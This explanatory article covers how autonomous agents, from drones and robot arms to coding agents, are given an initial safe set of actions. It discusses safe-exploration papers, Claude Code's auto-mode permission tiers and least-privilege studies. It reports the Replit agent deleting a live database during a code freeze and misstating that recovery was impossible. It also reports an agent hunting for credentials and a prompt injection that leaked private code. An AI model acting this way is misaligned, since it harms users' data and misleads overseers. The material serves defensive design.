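# How an autonomous AI agent gets its first set of safe actions

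## What is a starting region, and why does an agent need one?

An autonomous AI agent is a program that chooses its own actions to complete a task, observes the result of each and chooses again. Some agents control machines such as drones or robot arms. Others run on language models and open files, run commands or send messages. When an agent starts work in a place where nobody has yet watched it, the people responsible for it must decide which actions to allow and under what conditions. Those actions and conditions make up the agent's *starting region*.

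The question comes mostly from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) points out that common methods explore by acting at random or by assuming the best about whatever they have not tried, and neither approach avoids danger. A mistake in a video game loses a life, but a mistake on a physical machine may destroy the machine. Research on avoiding such harm is called safe exploration, and its papers usually write the starting region as S₀ and call it the "initial safe set" or "safe seed".

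### Two running examples

The first example comes from *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2016), in which an algorithm tuned the controller of a small commercial quadrotor, a drone with four rotors. The controller contained two numbers, called gains. One set how hard the drone tilted towards its target position, and the other damped its speed. In each trial the algorithm chose a pair of gains, and the drone had five seconds to move one metre and settle. Both gains could range from −0.6 to 0.1, although the researchers knew that positive values would crash the drone. They started the algorithm with both gains at −0.4, which made the drone fly badly but kept it stable. After thirty trials the algorithm had found gains that gave a quick, smooth response, without trying a pair that broke the safety limit.

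A robot arm poses the same problem. In *A computationally lightweight safe learning algorithm*, Baumann, Kowalczyk and colleagues (2023) simulated an arm with seven joints that had to reach a set point without hitting an obstacle. The algorithm had to choose a handful of controller settings, and a bad choice could break something.

The second example is a generic coding agent. A programmer asks a language model to fix a bug, and the model issues commands that the programmer's computer runs. It might list the files in a folder, run the project's tests, delete old files, install a package or upload the finished code. Most of these commands do no lasting harm, but a few could destroy the only copy of someone's work or send a password to a stranger.

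### The terms

An *action* is whatever the agent chooses in a single decision. For the quadrotor, it is a pair of gains used for five seconds of flight. For the coding agent, it is one complete command, including file names, because a delete command can be harmless or ruinous depending on which files it deletes.

The *environment* is everything that determines what an action leads to. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) uses the standard formal version, the Markov decision process: a set of states, a set of actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state, a reward for each step, and a starting state. The quadrotor's environment includes an onboard controller whose workings the manufacturer keeps secret. The coding agent's environment includes files, stored passwords, the network, and other people's services reached through it.

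A *safety constraint* is a condition that must hold at every step, often written g(a) ≥ 0 for an action a. For an arm, g(a) can be the smallest distance between the arm and an obstacle during the movement. In one experiment with the quadrotor, Berkenkamp and colleagues set g to 0.5 minus the drone's highest rate of rotation in radians per second, so g turns negative if the drone spins too fast. When there are several constraints, an action counts as safe only if it meets them all. With numeric constraints like these, the value of g also shows how close an action came to breaking the constraint, so a value of 0.02 is a warning. Most of the coding agent's constraints, such as "no file outside the project changes", are simply met or broken, so they give no warning beforehand.

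The *trusted region* is the set of actions that everyone treats as safe at a given moment. It begins as the starting region and may grow or shrink.

Expanding the starting region requires an *extension rule*, a way to infer from tried actions that some untried ones are safe. In a test world by Leike and colleagues, a robot that is not waterproof walks around an island on a grid, one square at a time, and at every step it receives its distance in squares from the nearest water. One step can change that distance by at most one. So if the distance is two, every possible next step is dry, even onto a square the robot has never visited. More generally, suppose the safety score g cannot change by more than L for each unit of change in the action (a property called Lipschitz continuity). If an action scores at least m, then every action within a distance of m/L of it is safe too.

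This works well for gains, which, unlike commands, sit on a number line. Of two delete commands that differ by a single character, one may remove a temporary folder and the other the whole project, so similar spelling is almost no evidence of similar effect. Extension rules for coding agents usually take another form, such as "every command that begins this way is fine", and they rely on somebody's understanding of the command rather than a measured margin.

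### What "safe" leaves unsaid

Nobody in this literature proves that an action is unconditionally safe. Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every trial in a sequence meets every constraint, provided that the constraint functions are as smooth as assumed and the sensor noise stays within bounds. In their flight experiments, they used a simpler, fixed confidence setting, which they say roughly limits the chance of failure in each trial rather than across all trials. Risk per trial accumulates, so if each of thirty flights independently had a 1% chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure would be about 26%.

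The conditions matter as much as the probability. When the same researchers flew the quadrotor around a circle at 1 m/s, aggressive settings tracked the path best and stayed within the limits. At higher speeds those settings became unsafe because the drone began to lag behind its target. The best settings at 1.8 m/s, the fastest safe speed the researchers reached, were gentler. A region trusted at one speed therefore can't be assumed safe at another. Likewise, a coding agent may safely delete a folder of build files on a machine that can regenerate them, but the same command can do real damage on a machine that can't.

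Conditions also include what the agent has already done. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, construct a small environment in which a good plan and a fatal plan share the same first move, so whether that move is safe depends on what comes next. They conclude that safety is a property of policies, meaning whole rules for choosing actions, and not of single actions or states. They call a policy δ-safe if, whenever someone calls a halt, the agent can return to its starting state with probability at least δ. (Their δ is a chance of success, whereas in Berkenkamp and colleagues' theorem δ is a chance of failure.) For the coding agent, reading a file of passwords may be acceptable, and so may contacting an outside server, but doing the first and then the second may not be. The term "set of safe actions" is therefore shorthand, and it is accurate only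 if the stated conditions cover the agent's history.

### Why a learner cannot start from nothing

Suppose an agent must choose between two actions, a and b, that look alike to it. In one possible world, a destroys the machine and b is harmless; in another, the roles are reversed. The agent has tried neither action, so it has the same information in both worlds and must choose a with the same probability p in both. Its chance of disaster is p in the first world and 1 − p in the second, so in at least one of them the chance is at least one half. A better algorithm does not help, because it has no data to work on yet. Only information that favours one world over the other can reduce the risk, and the agent must get it without trying a or b.

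García and Fernández (2014), in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, observe that a random explorer has to visit a bad state before it can label the state bad, and that visit is what safe exploration is meant to prevent. Berkenkamp and colleagues say the first obstacle in their problem is that they have no way to select a first safe parameter. They therefore assume that the starting region, S₀, is known, and note that in robotics a simulation or knowledge of the domain can often supply settings that are safe but perform poorly. Baumann and colleagues make the same assumption. Their example of a trivial starting region is a set of controls that barely moves the robot arm, which is too little to do the task but enough to begin from.

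That example also shows that an agent in doubt cannot always stay safe by doing nothing. Doing nothing is an action too, and somebody has to know that it is harmless. It is harmless for a robot arm at rest in an empty space, but not for a drone already in the air.

An agent may not need a starting region if it can recover from its mistakes, and much of reinforcement learning depends on such recovery. An environment is *ergodic* if the agent can get from any state to any other or, as Moldovan and Abbeel put it informally, if "any mistake can be forgiven eventually". In such an environment, an agent can start from nothing and learn from its errors. But a crashed helicopter cannot take off again, and most physical systems would break long before an agent finished exploring. Mistakes on a computer are easier to undo, since people can often restore a deleted file from a copy, but nobody can make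 a password secret again once it has left the machine.

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) considers agents that explore enough to eventually become optimal in any environment a computer could simulate. It proves that, unless near-perfect reward forever is attainable, such an agent will with probability 1 either be destroyed or become so incapacitated that it can no longer cause its own destruction. The paper proposes an agent that leaves exploration to a mentor instead. The theorem traces the danger to the agent not ruling out any computable environment in advance. Because it assumes such an agent and infinite time, it doesn't give a failure rate for a real drone.

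Even modest outside knowledge can help an agent explore safely. Moldovan and Abbeel simulated a rover exploring a two-by-one-kilometre patch of Mars for 15,000 steps. The rover began with a satellite height map, accurate to about a quarter of a metre, and the knowledge that it could climb slopes of up to 5 degrees and descend slopes of up to 45. An explorer with no safety condition soon got stuck in a crater. One that had to keep a 98% chance of getting home removed more than twice as much uncertainty about the terrain as the first (7,680 against 3,214 on their entropy measure), and one that accepted a 70% chance removed about eleven times as much as the first. When the required chance was 100%, safe exploration was no longer possible. With the same map and rover, the region therefore varied greatly with how much risk the researchers would accept.

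The extension rule also needs outside knowledge. An agent that knows one pair of gains is safe can infer nothing about the next pair unless it already assumes that neighbouring pairs behave alike. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) shows the usual arrangement. The algorithm is given a set of states and actions known to be safe, plus an assumption that the constraint varies regularly, which it uses to judge unvisited states near the known ones. In *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, Yang, Zheng and Li (2026) prove that an assumption of this kind is unavoidable. Once an agent has made full use of its current model of the environment, its safe zone can expand only if data from inside the zone provide information about the outside, and that requires some assumption of continuity. Designers must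 therefore give the agent both a first set of safe actions and a basis for generalising from them before it acts.

### Denial by default

Computer security researchers developed a related idea decades earlier, for programs and users rather than learners. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* listed eight design principles for controlling who may do what on a shared machine. Two of them are directly relevant to starting regions.

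The principle of *fail-safe defaults*, which Saltzer and Schroeder credit to a 1965 suggestion by E. Glaser, holds that a system should deny access by default and list the conditions under which it grants access. They prefer this to allowing everything and listing what to forbid, because designers of a large system will always give some objects too little thought, and those objects should stay inaccessible. The principle of *least privilege* holds that every program and user should have only the privileges the job requires, mainly to limit the damage from an accident or error.

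Denial by default blocks any action nobody has considered, and least privilege limits the list to actions the agent needs, but neither principle determines which actions are safe. For example, a coding agent whose job is to publish a release needs to be able to publish, which is among the most dangerous things it can do. A sensible starting region includes only actions that are both needed and safe. When a needed action fails the safety test, someone must supply more evidence that it is safe or do that part of the work by hand.

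### Two ways to get it wrong

A *false inclusion* is an unsafe action wrongly placed in the trusted region. In a later experiment with a different controller, the quadrotor researchers defined safety only by how closely the drone tracked its target, and the algorithm classified some very aggressive settings as safe. Those settings amplified noise in the measurements, and the researchers stopped the experiment after a serious crash. The constraint was at fault, because close tracking did not guarantee safe flight. With the added limit on rotation described above, the algorithm stopped before reaching the dangerous settings. A coding agent's designer would make a similar error by treating a file-search command as read-only and permitting every use of it, because on many systems the standard search command has an option that deletes whatever it finds.

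A *false exclusion* is a safe action wrongly left out. Berkenkamp and colleagues openly accept some of these. Their method looks for the best settings it can safely reach from S₀, so it never finds good settings that lie beyond unsafe ones. An agent can correct other false exclusions as it learns more. In one of Moldovan and Abbeel's grid worlds, the explorer at first judged a move unsafe because it could see no way back, then took it after seeing more of the map. For a coding agent, a ban on running the project's own tests is a false exclusion if the tests write only to a temporary folder. Yang and colleagues consider handwritten constraints especially prone to this error because they are usually too restrictive.

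Which error is easier to notice depends on the agent. Saltzer and Schroeder argue that a faulty rule for granting permission tends to refuse access, which people soon notice, while a faulty rule for forbidding things tends to allow access, which may go unnoticed in normal use. This fits the coding agent, whose user complains about the blocked tests within minutes but may never learn about the search command. The reverse can be true for the quadrotor. Flying with a false inclusion may cause an obvious crash, while nobody notices that the algorithm never tried some excellent gains.

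### Where the outside knowledge comes from

Designers have four main sources for a starting region. A *demonstration* is a recorded run of the task, by a person or an existing controller, that the agent can stay close to. A *sandbox* is an enclosed environment that limits which files, networks or objects the agent can reach. Human approval holds an action until a person has reviewed it. Staged permission starts the agent with a narrow set of actions and widens the set as the agent builds a track record.

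Demonstrations, sandboxes, human approval and staged permission all rely on knowledge that someone had before the agent acted. A demonstration is only as good as the demonstrator's understanding of the task, and it helps only where the new conditions resemble the old ones. Whoever builds a sandbox has to know which routes lead out of it. A person who approves commands has to recognise a dangerous one on sight. Staged permission looks most like learning from experience, but someone still has to choose the first stage before there is any experience to draw on.

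## What can designers count as safe before the agent has acted?

Before the agent has acted, designers have no trial results, so they have to judge an action by its type or by the safeguards in place if the agent goes wrong. They use five grounds: the action changes nothing, someone can undo it, it carries too little physical energy to injure anyone, an existing controller already does it, or a backup controller can recover from the result. Robot designers rely mostly on low energy, existing controllers and backups. Designers of coding agents rely mainly on read-only and reversible actions, since speed limits don't apply to commands.

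### Slow robot arms

Engineers installing an industrial robot arm often stand close to it during its program's first run so they can check each position. ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, provides a manual reduced-speed mode for this work. In that mode, the 2011 edition limits the tool's working point to 250 mm/s and allows it to move only while the operator holds an enabling switch. ISO replaced that edition in 2025, so installers should take the speed limit from the current one.

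Suppose the operator needs half a second to react and the arm brakes at 2 m/s². At the 250 mm/s limit, the arm travels about 14 centimetres before it stops. At 2 m/s it travels two metres and carries 64 times as much kinetic energy, because energy grows with the square of speed. Designers can make this argument while knowing almost nothing about the program, which may be full of mistakes. The argument covers every motion below the speed limit, so it gives them a wide starting region.

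Speed is only one source of harm, though. An arm that presses someone against a wall pushes with the force of its motors, and a slow approach doesn't reduce that force much. A welding torch can burn someone at any speed. A successful run at 250 mm/s also doesn't show that the arm will follow the same path at production speed, for the same reason that the quadrotor's best settings at 1 m/s became unsafe when it flew faster.

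### A backup controller that can recover

Lui Sha's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001) describes the Simplex architecture, which lets an unproven controller run a real machine. Engineers pair a complex controller that performs well, but that nobody can fully verify, with a backup simple enough to analyse. A small piece of decision logic monitors the machine and switches control to the backup before the machine reaches a state from which the backup could not recover.

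Engineers calculate the set of recoverable states from a model of the machine. Near its working point, the model is ẋ = Ax + Bu, where x lists positions and speeds relative to the target and u is the command. The backup sets u = Kx, which gives ẋ = (A + BK)x. They then look for a matrix P that makes V(x) = xᵀPx fall steadily whenever the backup is running. If the machine starts in the set of states where V(x) ≤ c, the backup therefore keeps it there. The engineers choose c so that the whole set lies within the machine's limits on position, speed and motor force. While V stays below c, with some margin, the complex controller may issue any command.

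For example, suppose a cart is rolling towards a wall at speed v and its backup is full braking, with deceleration b. The cart can recover as long as it is at least v²/2b from the wall. At 2 m/s with braking of 2 m/s², that is one metre. If the decision logic checks ten times a second, the cart can travel another 20 centimetres between checks, and more if it is accelerating, so the backup has to take over earlier.

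Simplex can therefore allow an untried action without anyone knowing what it will do, as long as designers know the worst it can do before the next check. Sha gives the example of the Boeing 777, which paired a sophisticated new flight controller with a secondary one that used the control laws of the older 747. That backup also had the advantage of an existing controller's service record.

The guarantee fails if the model is wrong, for instance because the machine carries a heavier load than A and B account for, or if a sensor misreports the state. A coding agent has a partial equivalent of a backup controller when someone can restore a database from a copy, but it has none for a leaked password.

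### First settings from a physical model

The quadrotor researchers could use textbook mechanics to rule out positive gains before any flight. At small angles, a drone accelerates sideways at about 9.8θ metres per second squared, where θ is its tilt in radians. Suppose the controller sets θ = k₁e + k₂ė, where e is the distance from the target and ė is the speed. Then ë = 9.8(k₁e + k₂ė), and e decays to zero only if both gains are negative.

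A real drone takes a moment to reach its commanded tilt. If that lag has a time constant of τ seconds, stability also requires |k₂| > τ|k₁|. The researchers' starting pair, (−0.4, −0.4), has equal gains, so the condition becomes τ < 1. A small quadrotor's lag is much shorter than one second, so the pair meets the condition by a wide margin.

Gains ten times larger would also satisfy the same model's condition, which depends only on the ratio between the gains. The model also omits sensor noise, which contributed to the crash described earlier. A designer who takes first settings from a model should stay well inside the model's limits, since it is least reliable where the physics it omits begins to matter.

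### What Claude Code allows without review

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, which works on a user's files and runs commands on the user's computer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, sets out a system that sorts actions into three tiers and sends only the last to a reviewer model:

1. Tools that cannot modify state run at once. They include reading files, searching text and navigating code. Actions that match a user's stored allow rules also run here, apart from very broad rules, which auto mode suspends.
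2. Writing and editing files inside the project directory also needs no review, on the ground that people can inspect those edits through version control, the software that records successive versions of a project.
3. Everything else goes to the reviewer model, including shell commands, web fetches, outside services, new subagents and file operations beyond the project.

When Anthropic published that article, Claude Code still asked the user before running commands or changing files unless the user chose otherwise. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. By November, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode, while sessions run from scripts or through the developer kit still started in manual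 mode. The starting region for a typical new user now includes the first two tiers, though the user may never have made a decision about them.

For the third tier, the reviewer model by default counts only the git repository (the version-controlled project folder) where the agent is working as inside the trusted area. A company's other repositories, cloud storage and internal services count as outside it until the user lists them.

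More than twenty default rules then block specific actions. Some cover destruction and leaks, such as overwriting shared history, deleting cloud storage in bulk or sending internal data out. Others stop the agent from weakening security, such as by turning off logging or editing its own permissions. The agent may not run code copied from outside repositories or search credential stores for usable passwords. It also may not skip review by pushing straight to the main branch, deploying to production or changing jobs it did not create. A few narrow exceptions let it install packages the project already declares and push to the branch it is working on.

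After applying the block rules and exceptions, the reviewer model checks what the user asked for. Anything the agent decides on its own counts as unauthorised, so "clean up my branches" does not permit a bulk deletion. By August, Anthropic had also added "hard denies", actions that the reviewer is designed never to approve. These include sending code or secrets outside. A user who wants such an action has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

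An agent can leak a password by fetching a web page, even though fetching looks like reading. If the agent writes the password into the address it requests, the server receives it. Anthropic's test attacks included credentials hidden in addresses.

### When reading does harm

A read-only action leaves files unchanged, but the agent now has whatever information it read. *SoK*, a survey of agent security (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2025), gives the example of permission to read email. The same permission lets an agent summarise meeting notes or extract password-reset links.

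Harm usually takes more than one action. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, describe a reported case in which a malicious instruction in a public code repository steered an agent into reading its user's private repositories and publishing the contents. The attack required one agent to have access to untrusted text, private data and a channel to the outside. The paper proposes that a session permanently record which of these the agent has had, and that the system refuse the third once the agent has had the other two. The record is permanent because information stays in the agent's context even after its permission to read is revoked. The proposal is still a design, with no evidence yet of how much ordinary work the rule would block.

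*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) extends the problem to groups of agents. If one agent can write to a place that another reads, permissions that look harmless on each agent's own list may be dangerous together.

Claude Code's tiers deal with part of this. In one incident at Anthropic, an agent hit an authentication error and searched environment variables and configuration files for other access tokens. The default rules block that behaviour. But the built-in file reading and text search belong to the first tier, so the reviewer model can intervene only when the agent searches through a shell command or later tries to use what it found. Anthropic also withholds tool results from the reviewer so that hostile text in them cannot influence it, which means the reviewer has no record of which secrets the agent has read.

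### When undo is incomplete

Reversibility is a good ground for counting an action as safe, because mistakes can be undone. When Anthropic graded real sessions for harm, it gave zero out of ten to a fully reversible action confined to the local workspace and seven to deleting rows from a production database. The difficulty is telling which actions are reversible.

Git can restore only what someone has committed to it. A command such as `git reset --hard` can discard a day's uncommitted changes. Anthropic now shows the reviewer model the state of the repository before such a command runs. Projects also commonly exclude some files from git, such as local databases and password files. If an agent overwrites one of them, git has no earlier version to restore, even though the file is inside the project.

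Even a perfect record of edits does not cover their consequences. If an agent changes a configuration file and a running program acts on it, restoring the file does not undo what the program did. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on 128 deliberately ambiguous prompts, which led to 253 state-changing actions. Of these, 36.8% were edits inside the project, which the reviewer model never saw. The problem was clearest in clean-up tasks. When the expected command-line tool was unavailable, agents edited the underlying state files instead, with much the same effect. The researchers chose ambiguous tasks to strain the system, so the share of such edits in ordinary work may be quite different, but agents can make them there too.

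An ordinary-looking command can also do more than its name suggests. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two tasks that auto mode allowed, and in both the agent ran exactly the command the user had requested. In one, a compiled deployment tool also replaced a source file with a comment, and in the other, a database update also dropped three tables. Git could recover the source file if someone had committed it, but recovering the tables would require a separate database backup. Neither the user's request nor the text of the command revealed the damage. An approval system blocked both commands after running them in a sandbox and examining the effects.

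### Permissions fitted to one task

General tiers apply to every job, so they tend to allow more than any one job needs. The principle of least privilege is to grant only the permissions a task requires. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa give the example of an assistant that connects to GitHub, a site that hosts code. If the user supplies an older type of access token with full repository scope, the assistant gets roughly 40 tools, including 16 that can make changes, and they work on every repository the user can access. To summarise the open issues in one repository, it needs only two read-only tools in that repository. A token restricted to that access would have prevented the theft of private code described above. It would also stop the assistant from fixing a failing build, which might well be the user's next request.

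Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, in *PAuth*, go further and authorise single operations. Existing systems typically let an agent use a bank's "transfer" function. Under PAuth, a request to send Bob $100 authorises only that transfer. *Beyond OAuth* (2026), which evaluates the system, treats the agent as untrusted and expects the server to ask the user about any call that departs from the task. Vague requests are a problem for this method because, if part of the task depends on something the agent has yet to look up, the agent must settle that detail before submitting the task, or the server will stop and ask.

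Permissions can be too broad in ways other than the choice of tool. An agent with the right tool can still email the wrong person, for example. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) also considers whether the current step needs the tool, which arguments the agent may pass, how much data the tool returns, and what authority a subagent inherits. The paper warns that a manipulated request may call for more authority than the user intended, and that a permission system that derives its limits from the request would then grant it.

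All these schemes depend on knowing the smallest set of actions that is sufficient for the task. In *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) define privilege escalation as any action outside that set, and acknowledge that people often don't know the set in advance. A developer who reports a bug rarely knows which files the repair will touch.

### Letting a model estimate the authority

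Designers could have a language model read the task and write the permissions. Yan, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested this on 120 terminal tasks in *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?*. They had each model list the files the agent could read, write or execute, then compared its answer with human-reviewed labels. Leading models often left out access that the task required and, in the same answer, granted access that it didn't. Asking the models to be more cautious therefore wouldn't be enough, because they would leave out even more of the required access. With more reasoning time, each model made its own kind of error more consistently.

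Splitting the job into two steps raised success on sensitive tasks by up to 15.8% for models that had been too strict, and it made attacks succeed less often against every model tested. The model first simulated the task and listed everything it might need, then checked each entry for relevance and sensitivity.

Other researchers give the agent several tools and observe which it picks. Yang, Bu and colleagues built 544 simulated scenarios for *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026). Each scenario had three ordinary tools and three more powerful ones, and any of the six could complete the task. Six of the eleven models used a powerful tool unnecessarily in more than 30% of scenarios. The small open model Qwen3-8B had the highest rate, 64.9%, while Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%.

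The 30% figure counts scenarios in which the agent turned to a powerful tool within five turns while an ordinary one remained untried, so it includes cases where the agent tried ordinary tools first. The ordinary tools were set to fail with temporary errors. GPT-5.2 began with a powerful tool in only 5 scenarios, but it turned to one after trying a single ordinary tool in 13 scenarios and after trying two in 35. A model that avoids powerful tools while ordinary ones work may therefore use them when the ordinary ones fail, and such failures are common in software work. Training models to refuse harmful requests did not reliably help. It lowered the rate of needless powerful-tool use from 68.8% to 62.5% in one small model and raised it from 50.4% to 60.7% in another.

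Agents may choose needlessly powerful tools partly because they don't know how powerful each tool is. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, reran the 544 scenarios on eight models with a label on every tool, such as "administer, cost 9/10". These labels cut needless use of powerful tools by up to 19.3 percentage points, while labels about response time had no such effect. On most models, however, the privilege labels mainly delayed the switch to powerful tools until the agent had tried all the ordinary ones. Adding an instruction to prefer low-privilege tools worked better. In the best case, the share of scenarios completed without any powerful tool rose from 18.8% to 51.1%.

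Training can do more, at least on tasks similar to those used in training. Tu and Tu (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, gave each training task a reviewed limit on the authority it needed and penalised a small model for exceeding it. On 500 held-out tasks, the model exceeded its limit in 0.79% of runs, down from 4.56% before training. On the 544 scenarios of Yang, Bu and colleagues, with the standard prompt, the trained model's rate was about the same as the original's (45.0% against 45.2%). It fell to 38.05% after 400 more training tasks, half of them modelled on those scenarios.

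A model may also lack the facts that determine what it is allowed to do. *SudoBench* (2026) pairs an authorised request with an unauthorised one. Without information about who may do what, the two look identical, and models got both right in only 5.8% of pairs. As with the two indistinguishable actions described earlier, a better model would not solve this problem. In one group of tasks, which tested whether models heed the source of an instruction, models with full information correctly declined 91.8% of unauthorised requests but carried out only 53.8% of authorised ones, so most of their errors were false exclusions.

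### A limit stated only in words

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. *AI-Powered Coding Tool Wiped Out a Software Company's Database* (Fortune, 2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the system. Lemkin had told it not to proceed without human approval. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but he recovered the data.

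The freeze was written in the agent's instructions, but the agent's database connection still allowed deletion. By contrast, if a robot arm is in reduced-speed mode and its program requests 2 m/s, the control system holds it to the limit. Replit responded with safeguards closer to the robot's limit. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced automatic separation of development databases from live ones and a mode in which the agent can plan without changing anything.

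Instructions have some effect, as the experiments with tool labels show, but they tend to weaken when people most need them. In the study by Yang, Bu and colleagues, a written rule to use the least powerful tool helped less once ordinary tools began to fail. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) recommends that explicit constraints set an agent's authority, regardless of what anyone has persuaded the model to do. It also recommends replacing long-lived passwords with short-lived credentials for each operation.

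Shi and colleagues prove that no program can decide, for every possible agent, whether it will ever attempt a forbidden action, which is a theoretical reason not to rely on predicting the agent. They construct an agent that simulates an arbitrary computer program and attempts a forbidden deletion only if that program halts. A perfect predictor would then solve the halting problem, which is impossible. The result rules out a general test of agents in advance but not enforcement, because a database can refuse the deletion when the request arrives without predicting it.

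Enforcement still depends on someone correctly setting the boundary between safe and unsafe actions. Lecture slides from UT Austin recommend that the code of an unattended system require approval at the point where effects become shared or irreversible. They also recommend checking the outcome directly, because the agent's own report is not evidence. Lemkin's agent, for instance, was wrong about the rollback. A designer who wants to count deletion as reversible should test restoring a copy of the database from backup before the agent starts work, and confirm that the agent cannot delete the backup.

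## How much can demonstrations show to be safe?

Designers can't always write down which actions are safe, but somebody can often demonstrate the task safely while a computer records it. The recording contains the states the machine passed through and usually the commands that took it there. If the demonstration ended well, those states were safe at least once, for that operator and in those conditions. To trust anything the operator did not do, the agent needs a rule for generalizing from the demonstration.

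### Building a region from successful runs

Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2019), in *Safety Augmented Value Estimation from Demonstrations (SAVED)*, used recorded runs to train a da Vinci surgical robot. Their method suits repetitive tasks that start in nearly the same place each time and have a known goal. The user supplies a test for whether a state breaks a constraint, along with demonstrations that may be slow but break none. SAVED then works as follows:

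1. It puts every state from every successful run into a *safe set*. At first, these states all come from the demonstrations.
2. It also counts any state within a chosen distance of a recorded one as safe.
3. It trains a model on the recordings to predict how the robot responds to commands.
4. It simulates many short plans, each several times because the predictions are uncertain. It discards a plan if too many of its simulations break a constraint, or if any of them ends outside the safe set.
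5. The robot carries out the first command of the best remaining plan, and SAVED plans again.
6. If the run reaches the goal, its states join the safe set.

The robot may therefore leave the safe set partway through a plan, as long as the model predicts that it can get back. This lets it find faster routes than the demonstrator's.

In one test, a robot had to wrap a thread around its second arm to tie a surgical knot. The researchers gave it 100 hand-coded runs averaging about 34 steps and required it to stay within a centimetre of them. Over its first 50 attempts, which took about an hour, it succeeded more than 75% of the time, though it occasionally violated constraints. Two competing methods succeeded less than 5% of the time. After training, the robot tied the knot in all 20 trials, in about 22 steps each. That is a good result, but 20 trials are too few to rule out a 10% failure rate,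 since a robot that fails one time in ten would still succeed 20 times in a row about 12% of the time.

The distance in step 2 is the extension rule, and the recordings don't determine it. In a simulated navigation task, the robot barely explored when the researchers set the distance too low, and it wandered into unsafe areas when they set it too high. The robot finished that task consistently with twenty demonstrations, but only sometimes with ten.

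The safe set also doesn't record the order of events. When the robot had to trace a figure of eight, it found a shortcut to the goal where the path crosses itself. Every state on the shortcut belonged to a successful run, but the robot had skipped part of the task. The researchers had to split the figure into two segments and train on each separately.

### Safe sets from camera images

Distance is a reasonable measure when a state is a short list of positions and speeds. It works badly for camera images, because two pictures of the same scene can differ in most of their pixels. In *LS3* (Latent Space Safe Sets), Wilcox, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) trained one neural network to compress each image into 32 numbers and another to estimate from those numbers whether the robot could finish the task from that state.

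The second network learned from failures as well as successes. For a simulated navigation task, the researchers recorded 50 successful runs and 50 that steered into an obstacle. They also tested a version of LS3 without the rule that plans must end in the safe set. These are the rates during training:

| Simulated task | Success with the rule | Success without it | Violations with the rule | Violations without it |
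|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigating around an obstacle | 98.8% | 81.8% | 0.5% | 1.9% |
| Reaching past a forbidden zone | 87.0% | 73.6% | 10.2% | 24.7% |
| Pushing three blocks | 64.8% | 36.6% | 10.7% | 12.2% |

The rule helped on every task, but a violation rate of 10% would be unacceptable on most real machines. A competing method had a violation rate of 3.3% on the block task. Wilcox and colleagues attribute this to its lower success rate (42.5%), which meant it spent less time near the places where violations happen. Violation rates are therefore hard to compare between robots that complete different amounts of the task.

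LS3 also relaxes its own rule. On most tasks, a plan must end in a state that the network scores at 0.8 or higher. If the planner finds no such plan, it lowers the threshold to 0.64, then to about 0.51, and so on until a plan qualifies. This keeps the robot moving, but it weakens the protection when the robot has no trusted way back. If a reliable backup controller is available, a designer could have the robot switch to it instead of lowering the threshold.

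### Barrier functions learned from experts

SAVED and LS3 come with no proof of safety. Robey, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, set out to provide one for machines whose equations of motion are known. A *control barrier function* h gives every state x a score, which is zero or more inside the trusted region and negative outside it. If the machine moves according to ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, where u is the command, then every state must have some permitted command for which

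∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −k h(x).

The left side is the rate at which the score changes, and k is a positive constant. With k = 1 and a score of 0.1, the score can fall by at most 0.1 per second. At the edge of the region, where the score is zero, it cannot fall at all, so the machine stays inside. A filter can check the commands of any other controller and replace any that violate the inequality with the nearest command that satisfies it. The Simplex architecture's V(x) ≤ c serves a similar purpose, but engineers calculate that boundary from a model and a backup controller, whereas here the recordings help determine the boundary.

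Robey and colleagues search for a smooth function h that meets three conditions:

- At the states the expert visited, apart from those near the edge, h exceeds a positive margin.
- At closely spaced points in a thin layer around the expert's states, h is below a negative margin.
- At every state the expert visited, the expert's own command satisfies the inequality with room to spare.

Because h and its slope can change only so fast, the margins also cover the gaps between points if the points are close enough together. The number of points needed grows quickly with the number of dimensions. Covering a region ten spacings wide takes roughly 100 points in two dimensions and a million in six, and describing the positions and headings of two aircraft takes six dimensions.

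The second condition labels some untried points as unsafe because the function must have an edge somewhere. In a two-dimensional test, every point with both coordinates at most 1 was safe. The learned region was only a ring, with an inner radius of about 0.23 and an outer radius of about 0.4, so it wrongly excluded the safe points outside the ring and in its middle. As a partial remedy, the researchers say designers can also treat an enclosed area as safe if the machine can't leave it without passing through the ring.

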